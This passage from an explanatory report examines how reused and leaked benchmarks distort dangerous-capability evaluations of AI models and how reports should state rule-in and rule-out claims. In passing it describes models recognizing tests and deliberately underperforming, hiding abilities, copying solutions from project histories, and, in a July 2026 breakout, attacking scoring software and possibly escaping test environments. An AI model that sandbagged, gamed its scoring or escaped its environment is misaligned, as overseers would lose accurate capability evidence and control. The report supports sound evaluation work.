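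The cause of the drops is less clear. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never submitted to the projects concerned, which limits leaks but does not stop developers from training on the benchmark after its release. An added requirement also gives a model one more way to fail, and a rule that goes against a project's usual conventions tests attention to instructions as much as programming. The new tests could also contain errors. The rerun included no model known to have had no exposure to DeepSWE. If such a model also lost 13 points, the alterations would explain the whole drop.

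Altering both older and newer problems can help show whether a drop in score comes from prior exposure or from added difficulty. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) tested two models on original and altered versions of older and newer programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 12.3 points on the altered versions of the older problems but gained 2 points on those of the newer ones. If the alterations had simply made problems harder, its scores should have fallen on both. Gemini 3 Flash lost 8.6 and 6.5 points, which could mean either that its training data included both groups or that the alterations were harder for it. The result for Claude is also uncertain, because its training data may have included some of the newer problems. They start in January 2025, the date up to which Anthropic says the model's knowledge is reliable, but its training data runs to July 2025.

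An evaluator who tries many kinds of alterations and reports the one with the biggest drop is selecting a result, just as a developer does by reporting the best of ten variants. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to fix the set of alterations before scoring and to report both scores with intervals. They treat a drop larger than chance would explain as evidence, but not proof, that a model relies on a familiar pattern.

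Paraphrasing test items is a milder change, but it can fail to expose a leak. Xiao and Cheng analyzed models that other researchers had trained on the paraphrased items. The models did better on the paraphrases than on the originals, so comparing the two did not reveal the leak. Comparing the paraphrases with newly generated items showed inflation of about 33 points.

### Combining old and new results

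If the old and new scores agree, the evaluator can pool them. For example, if a model gets 120 of 200 old items and 112 of 200 new ones right, the gap is 4 points, which is less than one standard error, and the pooled score is 58%. But with sets this small, the gap could fail to be significant even if the old score is 8 points too high, so the lack of a significant gap is a weak reason to trust the old items fully.

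A compromise is to give the old score less weight. Suppose the evaluator thinks the old score might be off by about 5 points in either direction, beyond its sampling error. Each score's weight is then proportional to

1 / (standard error² + possible bias²)

The new score has a variance of 12 and the old one 12 + 25 = 37 (in squared points), so the old score gets about a quarter of the weight. If both scores are 60%, the combined standard error is 3.0 points, between the 2.4 for full pooling and the 3.5 for the new items alone. The odds for 55% over 70% are roughly 100 to 1, compared with 1,090 to 1 under full pooling. If the evaluator expects the bias to be upward, as with a leak, they should subtract the expected inflation from the old score before combining the two.

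If a model scores much lower on the new test than on the old one, and models that were never exposed to the old test show no such gap, evaluators should stop using the old score as a measure of the model's ability. If the unexposed models show the same gap, the old score is sound and the new items are harder, so an average of the two scores would not represent performance on either test.

An old test with inflated scores may still rank models well. Xiao and Cheng compared the rankings of 47 public models on original and paraphrased items from four benchmarks. The rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Leaks had raised most models' scores by similar amounts, if at all. But a model that researchers had deliberately trained on GSM8K fell 17 places on the paraphrased items. The public models date from around 2024, and the recent ERNIE results suggest that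 leaks can now differ much more between models.

Regularly renewing a benchmark also makes scores harder to compare from year to year, because they come from different items. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports results on both the new and previous editions of the company's coding benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. Cognition deliberately made the new edition harder, with stricter grading and reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code, so every model's score should drop. SWE-2's larger drop could come from overfitting to the old edition or from a weakness on bigger tasks, and the two overall scores are not enough to tell which.

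Shared items make scores on different editions of a test comparable. Suppose an old model scored 60% on the first edition and also 60% on the items that the second edition keeps. A newer model scores 75% on those shared items but 60% on the second edition's new items. The newer model is then better by about 15 points, and the new items are harder by about as much. Researchers can make the same inference more carefully with statistical models of item difficulty. The precision of the comparison depends on the number of shared items, with a standard error of about 6 points for 50 items and 3 for 200.

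The inference fails if the shared items have leaked. The newer model's 75% might then come from memorized answers, in which case the model is no better than the old one and the new items are no harder. Evaluators can keep the shared items private, replace some of them in each edition and remove any on which a model does suspiciously well. If the old model is still available, running it on the new items as well is safer.

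### How long a new test stays new

In October 2026, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) found stated training cutoffs as late as June 2026, for Anthropic's current models and Grok 4.7. A test using only tasks from after those cutoffs had a few months of material to draw on. Some developers give two dates. For example, Nemotron 3 Ultra's main training data ends in September 2025, but its later training data runs to May 2026. Only the later date is safe to use. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no stated cutoff for DeepSeek's or Qwen's models, while *BioStudyBench* lists dates for both and attributes them to the developers. When the cutoff is in doubt, a tester can use tasks that first appeared after the model's release.

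Results also become less informative as they age. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) used models' monthly scores on LiveCodeBench to predict their later ones. Predictions based on the previous month's problems were off by 8.2 points on average, while those based on problems a year older were off by 18.7. Leaks and changes in the contests may both contribute to this.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 as the successor to SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models improved a great deal in that time, but some also copied solutions from the projects' version histories. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with DeepSWE in June, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after finding the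 faulty tasks. MaxxBench, which uses altered versions of DeepSWE tasks, appeared four months after Artificial Analysis made the switch.

The GSM1k paper promised to publish the problems by June 2025 at the latest, so nobody should now count GSM1k as a fresh test. A few finished problems were also held back from every company's model, to check whether the rest had leaked through testing.

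## Reporting a dangerous-capability result

A report on a dangerous-capability evaluation usually supports either a rule-out claim, that the model lacks the capability, or a rule-in claim, that the model has it. A rule-out claim can help justify a release, while a rule-in claim leads the developer to add safeguards, limit access or delay the release. If a rule-in claim is wrong, the developer spends effort on unnecessary safeguards and people may lose access to a useful model, whereas a wrong rule-out claim may lead the developer to release a dangerous model without protection.

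The strength of a test's evidence can depend on whether a model scores low or high. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, gives an invented example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. Answering such questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it has the skill, and harder tests would be needed.

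### How reuse affects each claim

Reusing a test can push a score up or down, and the direction determines which claim suffers.

| What happened | Usual effect on the score | Claim it weakens most |
|---|---|---|
| Answers leaked into the training data | Too high | Rule-in |
| Testers tuned their prompts on the test items | Too high | Rule-in |
| The developer trained the model to refuse or forget the items | Too low | Rule-out |
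| The developer kept the version with the lowest score | Too low | Rule-out |
| The model recognized the test and held back | Too low | Rule-out |

Leaked answers can cause a false alarm, because a model may recite the answers to questions about a task it could not help anyone carry out. As the earlier calculations showed, leaks do much less harm to a rule-out claim. The same is true of tuning prompts to the test items. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, warns that elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, can overfit. If the model still scores low after such tuning, the tester has more reason to believe the low score.

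The opposite problem arises when a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests or uses unlearning, which is meant to remove particular knowledge. If the training examples include a public test's items or close copies, the model may fail those items but still help with similar requests. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that an attacker may be able to recover knowledge a model appears to have unlearned.

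In the earlier example, a capable model passes a test with probability 0.9 and an incapable one with probability 0.05. A fail then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.1, or 9.5, against capability. Now suppose that developers have trained half of all capable models to refuse or forget the test's items, and that these models fail with probability 0.9. A capable model's chance of failing becomes

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

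and the ratio drops to 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. The table shows what this does to a reader who starts at even odds, as might be reasonable for the successor to a model that was already near the threshold of concern.

| Capable models that hide the ability on these items | Ratio against capability after a fail | Probability of capability after a fail | Ratio for capability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
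| None | 9.5 | 10% | 18 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 13% | 17 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 16% | 16 |
| 25% | 3.2 | 24% | 14 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 34% | 10 |
| All | 1.1 | 49% | 2 |

If some capable models hide an ability, a fail is weaker evidence that a model lacks it, just as leaked test items make a pass weaker evidence that a model has it. Hiding barely affects the evidence from a pass unless it is very common. Testing again with other items from the same public benchmark does little to repair a claim that a model lacks the ability, because a model that hides it and was trained on the whole benchmark will probably fail those items too. Two independent fails would give a likelihood ratio of about 90 in favor of the model lacking the ability if no capable models hid it, but only 2.2 if half of them did.

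Refusals lower scores in practice. In 2026, SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks from AI, tested two versions of an OpenAI model. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes one agentic test on which the version intended for launch refused the whole task. The other, which had no refusal training, got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on that test. A report that gave only the first result could have made a refusal look like a lack of ability.

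Partial refusals are harder to interpret. On a test about human pathogens, SecureBio found that two older models refused 35% and over 90% of the items, yet outscored a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on the items they did answer. If a model refuses 35% of a test and gets 66% of the rest right, it scores 43% if refusals count as wrong answers and 66% if they are left out. The 66% may overstate or understate the model's ability, since the refused items can be easier or harder than the rest. Refusals can also be hard to count. In some agentic tasks, the pre-release model stated a refusal and then produced work that earned marks.

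These refusals were visible in the transcripts. A model that has unlearned the answers to particular items may instead answer them wrongly, as a model that never learned them would. New items can help distinguish the two cases. If training suppressed an ability only on the public items, the model should score higher on new ones, whereas contamination usually makes it score lower on them. If it scored 60% on 200 old items and 70% on 200 equally hard new ones, the gap would be about twice its standard error. Similar scores on both sets would not rule out suppression, because the training may also have taught the model to refuse new items of that kind. To check for this, evaluators need to test a version without refusal training or make a serious attempt to get around the refusals.

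A developer can also bias a rule-out claim, without meaning to hide anything, by using test scores to choose which model to release. Suppose safety training produces ten equally able versions of a model, and the developer releases the one with the lowest score on the 200-item test because it looks safest. If the versions' errors correlate at 0.8, the lowest score will be about 2.4 percentage points too low on average. A score of 120 would favor a true rate of 55% over 70% by about 33 to 1 if only one version had been tested, but by only about 2 to 1 if it is the lowest of the ten scores. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the selective testing already seen on ordinary benchmarks could spread to safety tests.

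Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognizes a test. In 2026, developers reported signs in their system cards, which they publish with new models, that some models can tell when they are being evaluated. Well-known public items are plausibly easier to recognize, since the training data may include discussions of them as tests. Recognition lowers a score only if the model also changes its answers. In that case, the model may underperform on every familiar test, and agreement between those tests will add little to a rule-out claim.

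### What an old test adds as models improve

Developers often give each new model the tests that its predecessors took. How much these tests can detect depends on the highest level of ability they test for. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) place all dangerous abilities on one scale and estimate a model's level as the highest point at which any test detects an ability. They assume that tests can miss an ability the model has but never detect one it lacks, so the estimate is a lower bound.

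Let r(u) be the tests' rate of detection at level u. The chance that the estimate comes out at y or lower is

F(y) = exp( −∫ r(u) du ), with the integral running from y to the true level

The formula comes from dividing the range between y and the true level into many small steps. In each step, the chance that the tests detect the ability is r(u) times the width of the step. The estimate stays at or below y only if the tests miss the ability at every step, so the chances of a miss multiply. As the steps become smaller, the product of these chances approaches the exponential in the formula.

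Suppose r is 2 everywhere and the true level is 3. The estimate then falls short by about 0.5 on average. If the threshold of concern is 2.5, the tests have a 63% chance (1 − exp(−2 × 0.5)) of detecting that the model has crossed it.

Now suppose that no test goes above level 2. The estimate cannot exceed 2, so it falls short by about 1.5, with 1 from the missing tests and about 0.5 from ordinary misses. These tests cannot detect that a model has crossed a threshold at 2.5, no matter how many times the developer runs them. A developer who reported "no evidence of crossing the threshold" would be right, but the tests would have given the same result for a far more dangerous model.

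In an example by Bova and colleagues, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. With a low but constant detection rate, the tests miss the model's crossing of the threshold less than 10% of the time, even after the model has reached the top of the scale. If the rate drops sharply above level 6, they miss it 40% of the time. Making the tests below level 6 four times as sensitive cuts this to about 10%, mostly because they are then very likely to detect the model between levels 5 and 6. When the threshold lies well beyond the drop, the tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

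Bova and colleagues assume that each new model in a series passes every test its predecessor passed. Under this assumption, passing an old test again, or a new test below the current capability estimate, adds nothing to the estimate. Only new tests above the current estimate, or tests that have become relevant because the true level has risen since the last model, can raise it. They recommend dividing effort between tests just beyond the current estimate and tests of much more severe abilities, because a program with only the first kind would fall far behind if capabilities jumped.

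The model's assumption that old passes add nothing is reasonable for the narrow question of how high an AI system's abilities reach. But old tests can still help check the evaluation itself. If a successor fails an easy test that its predecessor passed, it has more likely refused, held back or run into a technical fault than lost the ability. This would be a reason to distrust its failures on harder tests too.

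A better prompt or tool might turn an old fail into a pass. Suppose a model's estimated capability is 2.5 but its true level is 3. If each test gives the same result when repeated, rerunning the tests on an equally able successor leaves the estimate at 2.5. Bova and colleagues also describe an alternative in which each test has a new chance to detect the ability. With a detection rate of 2, the rerun would have a 63% chance of raising the estimate. Which assumption is more accurate depends on why the tests missed the ability the first time.

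The assumption of a single scale is also doubtful. An AI model might do well on questions that need rare knowledge and badly on tasks that need careful use of software, and nobody can say in general which of these abilities is "higher". It is safer to apply Bova and colleagues' model separately to each kind of ability. The assumption that tests never detect an absent ability fails when answers leak, and the estimate is then no longer a lower bound. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out false positives.

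The formula's most serious weakness for rule-out claims is that it multiplies the chances of a miss as though misses were independent. If the threshold is 1.5, the true level is 3 and the detection rate is 2, the formula gives a 5% chance that the tests miss the crossing. But a 20% chance that the model hides its abilities on every test would raise the chance of a miss to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24%. More tests of the same kind could not bring it below 20%.

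### What current biology and cyber tests can still show

Biology benchmarks show how quickly a test can lose its value for ruling out a capability. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a report from the research organization RAND. A harder set of tasks still distinguishes between models, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think could be relevant to real-world risk.

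They used item response theory, which estimates abilities and item difficulties together, as the hierarchical model described earlier does. In the theory's simplest form, the information an item provides about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. An item that a model gets right 98% of the time therefore provides about a thirteenth as much information as one it gets right half the time.

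Easy items can also hide a large change. Suppose two models both get all 150 easy items right on a 200-item benchmark, but of the 50 hard items, the older model gets 10 right and the newer one gets 30. The overall score rises from 80% to 90%, while the score on the hard items triples from 20% to 60%. A developer who expects the hard items to matter most should report them separately and choose them before seeing the new model's results.

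The answer format can make a test saturate early. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested o1 and o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's test of practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct option, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio later used its recommended version, which asks for every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier version did not show o3's improvement over o1, possibly because both models were near the highest score it allowed.

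Reed and colleagues suggest that a model's scoring below human experts can serve as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. The newest models no longer meet that condition on SecureBio's knowledge tests. In April 2026, the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than any expert who took it, though experts often answered only some of the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored higher than every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. On three of them, it scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before.

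These results make it hard to rule out that a model has expert-level biological knowledge. They are weaker evidence that it could help someone cause harm, which also depends on practical skill, equipment and judgment. SecureBio's experts found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave meaningful help to specialists but still needed human input. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that publicly described biology benchmarks have all saturated rapidly but leave out many real-world difficulties, so it is unclear what the saturation implies for risk.

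SecureBio gives a margin of ±0.3 points for GPT-5.5's virology score, based on at least ten runs of 322 questions. This margin is too small to include item-sampling error, which could be as much as 2.8 points and matters for any claim about virology troubleshooting in general. On World-Class Bio, a test of very rare knowledge that had 96 questions in April, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. Item-sampling error in the 68% score could be nearly five points, but the improvement is more certain because both models answered the same questions.

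SecureBio measures safeguards separately from capabilities, which makes its results easier to use. In a test after its limited release, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. A developer could reasonably decide that a capable model is safe to release because its safeguards work, but that claim requires different evidence from ruling out the dangerous capability.

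Private test questions are usually hard for readers to assess. The 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether these called for recall of facts, reasoning or planning. They argue that one example, with sensitive parts removed, would help readers a great deal and expose very little of the test. Keeping the questions private also does not reduce the error from having so few of them. With 33 questions, the standard error can be as high as 8.7 percentage points.

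In cybersecurity, a faulty test run can itself reveal a capability. According to Angulo and colleagues, an independent investigation of the July 2026 breakout described earlier found that the models had aimed their attack at the scoring software. The scores from those runs are poor evidence of ability on the intended tasks, but breaking into other systems is direct evidence of cyber ability. A report that discarded the runs as invalid would omit the most important result.

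### What reporting standards leave out

McCaslin and colleagues drew up STREAM's 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report gets one point, half a point or none for each criterion. Several criteria are directly relevant to rule-out claims. A report should state which scores would show that a capability is present or absent, and whether the developer set those thresholds before the test. It should also state which safeguards were active, including any unlearning, and what results would have changed the conclusion.

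None of the STREAM criteria requires a report to state whether the model had seen the test items or how often the developer had used them before. One of the sample texts states that an AI grader's training data excluded the test questions, but the standard does not require the same statement about the model that took the test. A report could therefore satisfy every criterion and still omit the information needed to correct for reuse. McCaslin and colleagues present STREAM as the first version of a standard for clear reporting, and warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe.

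Angulo and colleagues designed a form that covers much of what is missing. It has four fields for each published score:

1. The score on each subgroup of items, with the number of items and an interval.
2. The elicitation budget, including the software used and the number of attempts.
3. The status of each of the five contamination routes, as "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".
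4. Whether others can generate new items by the same procedure.

The form sets a strict standard for what counts as controlled. In one sample record, the evaluator had turned off the network and reviewed the transcripts, but had not monitored the boundary of the test environment. Under the form's rules, the claim that no answers were available during the run is changed to "unknown", because a model that escaped the environment could also have altered the transcripts.

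Together the two standards cover most of what a reader needs, but both leave out the test's history.

| Question | STREAM | Contamination form |
|---|---|---|
| Which scores would rule the capability in or out? | Yes | No |
| Could the model have seen the answers? | No | Yes, by five routes |
| Which safeguards were active? | Yes | No |
| How many runs were there, and how uncertain is the score? | Yes | Mostly left to STREAM |
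| How often had the developer used these items before? | No | No |
| How many versions did the developer try? | Only the versions behind the reported results | No |

Actual reports fall well short of either standard. Reed and colleagues checked the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Of the 23 criteria they could apply, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question and stating what evidence would have overturned the conclusion. These combined figures overstate how well the individual reports did. For its best-documented test, the Gemini report met five of 19 applicable criteria at least in part.

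For most of the tests, two analysts scored each report separately and settled disagreements with the third author, and the companies had a chance to object. All three reports predate STREAM, so the comparison shows what developers chose to disclose without it, and newer reports may be better.

The more recent audit, by Angulo and colleagues, covers 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Only two of these documents fully described what had been done about leaks of the items themselves, and another six mentioned the subject. Five gave a complete elicitation budget, and none addressed all five routes. System cards disclosed the least, which the researchers attribute to the need to describe dozens of evaluations in limited space.

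These figures are approximate because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed. On the question about leaked items, they agreed on 69% of the documents in the main comparison. Many disagreements were about whether a question applied rather than what the document contained. The general finding of sparse disclosure doesn't depend on those cases, but small differences between the percentages mean little.

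Other reporting schemes give reuse little weight. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for publishing results, records contamination only in free-text notes about limitations, which do not count toward its measure of a report's completeness. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) would let developers cite an expensive recent evaluation that is still valid instead of repeating it. This is sensible as long as the new report labels the result as old, so that readers don't count it twice or assume it describes the current model.

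### Official requirements

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model by the time the model goes on the market, with a possible delay of up to 15 business days. For their most capable models, they must send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or another listed exception applies.

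The company must also update a report when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. One listed ground is a development that materially undermines the evaluations' external validity, meaning how well their results carry over to real-world conditions. Evidence that a model had been hiding an ability on the test items would plausibly qualify. A leak of the test items that had produced a misleadingly high score might also qualify, but a leak would not usually weaken a safety case that rested on a low score.

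According to the International Network's guidance, an appendix to the code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The AI Office can also ask for a detailed description of the evaluations and their results. But signatories must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive material. An outside reader may therefore be unable to find out how often a developer used a test, even if the regulator can.

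In the United States, NIST invited comments until March 31, 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft voluntary guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the US and the EU, built on that draft in July. The network advises outside evaluators to consider the risk of contamination, keep questions or answers private, and check whether a benchmark still separates the best models. It also asks them to document every change they make while refining a test procedure, why they made it, and how it affected the results. Such a record would reveal much of the selection that current reports omit. But the guidance has no legal force, and it does not cover the interpretation of results, on which a rule-out claim depends.

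### A report entry for the 200-item test

Suppose the developer starts by treating true rates of 55% and 70% as equally likely. Before testing, it decides to rule out the capability only if the results bring the probability of the 70% rate below 5%. The table compares a brief report entry with a fuller one for the same model, using invented details.

| | Brief entry | Full entry |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 120 of 200 right (60%) | 120 of 200 right (60%; 95% interval 53% to 67%), one run, no refusals |
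| Item origin | Not stated | An outside contractor wrote the items in 2024; public since January 2025 |
| Previous uses | Not stated | The developer tested four earlier models on them and used them to compare versions of this one |
| Models tried | Not stated | Ten versions of about equal ability; the released version scored lowest |
| Contamination status | Not stated | Leaked answers: unknown, nobody searched the training data. Training to refuse or forget these items: none, according to the developer. Recognition of the test: unknown, not assessed |
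| Held-out or fresh results | Not stated | An outside evaluator wrote 200 new items after training ended and tested only the released version: 124 right (62%; interval 55% to 69%) |
| Resulting confidence | "Below the 70% threshold. Capability ruled out." | Odds of about 5 to 1 for 55% over 70%, or a 17% chance of 70%. Capability not ruled out; safeguards remain in place |

Someone who read only the brief entry would calculate odds of 33 to 1 against a 70% rate, or a 3% chance, which meets the developer's standard. Someone who read the full entry would reduce the old result to about 2 to 1, because the released version had the lowest of ten scores. The fresh result has a ratio of about 2.5 and needs no correction for selection, since the evaluator tested only one version. Multiplying the two gives odds of 5 to 1.

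It is unknown whether answers leaked, but this matters little here because a leak would probably have raised the score. It matters more that the model may have recognized the test. If it scored below its ability on both sets because it recognized the test, even 5 to 1 is too favorable to the rule-out claim, and more items of the same kind would not correct it. If it did not, another 400 fresh items with the same success rate would bring the odds to about 31 to 1, enough to meet the developer's standard for choosing between those two rates. A true rate of 65% would still fit the results well, so the developer would also need to have said in advance whether 65% is acceptable.
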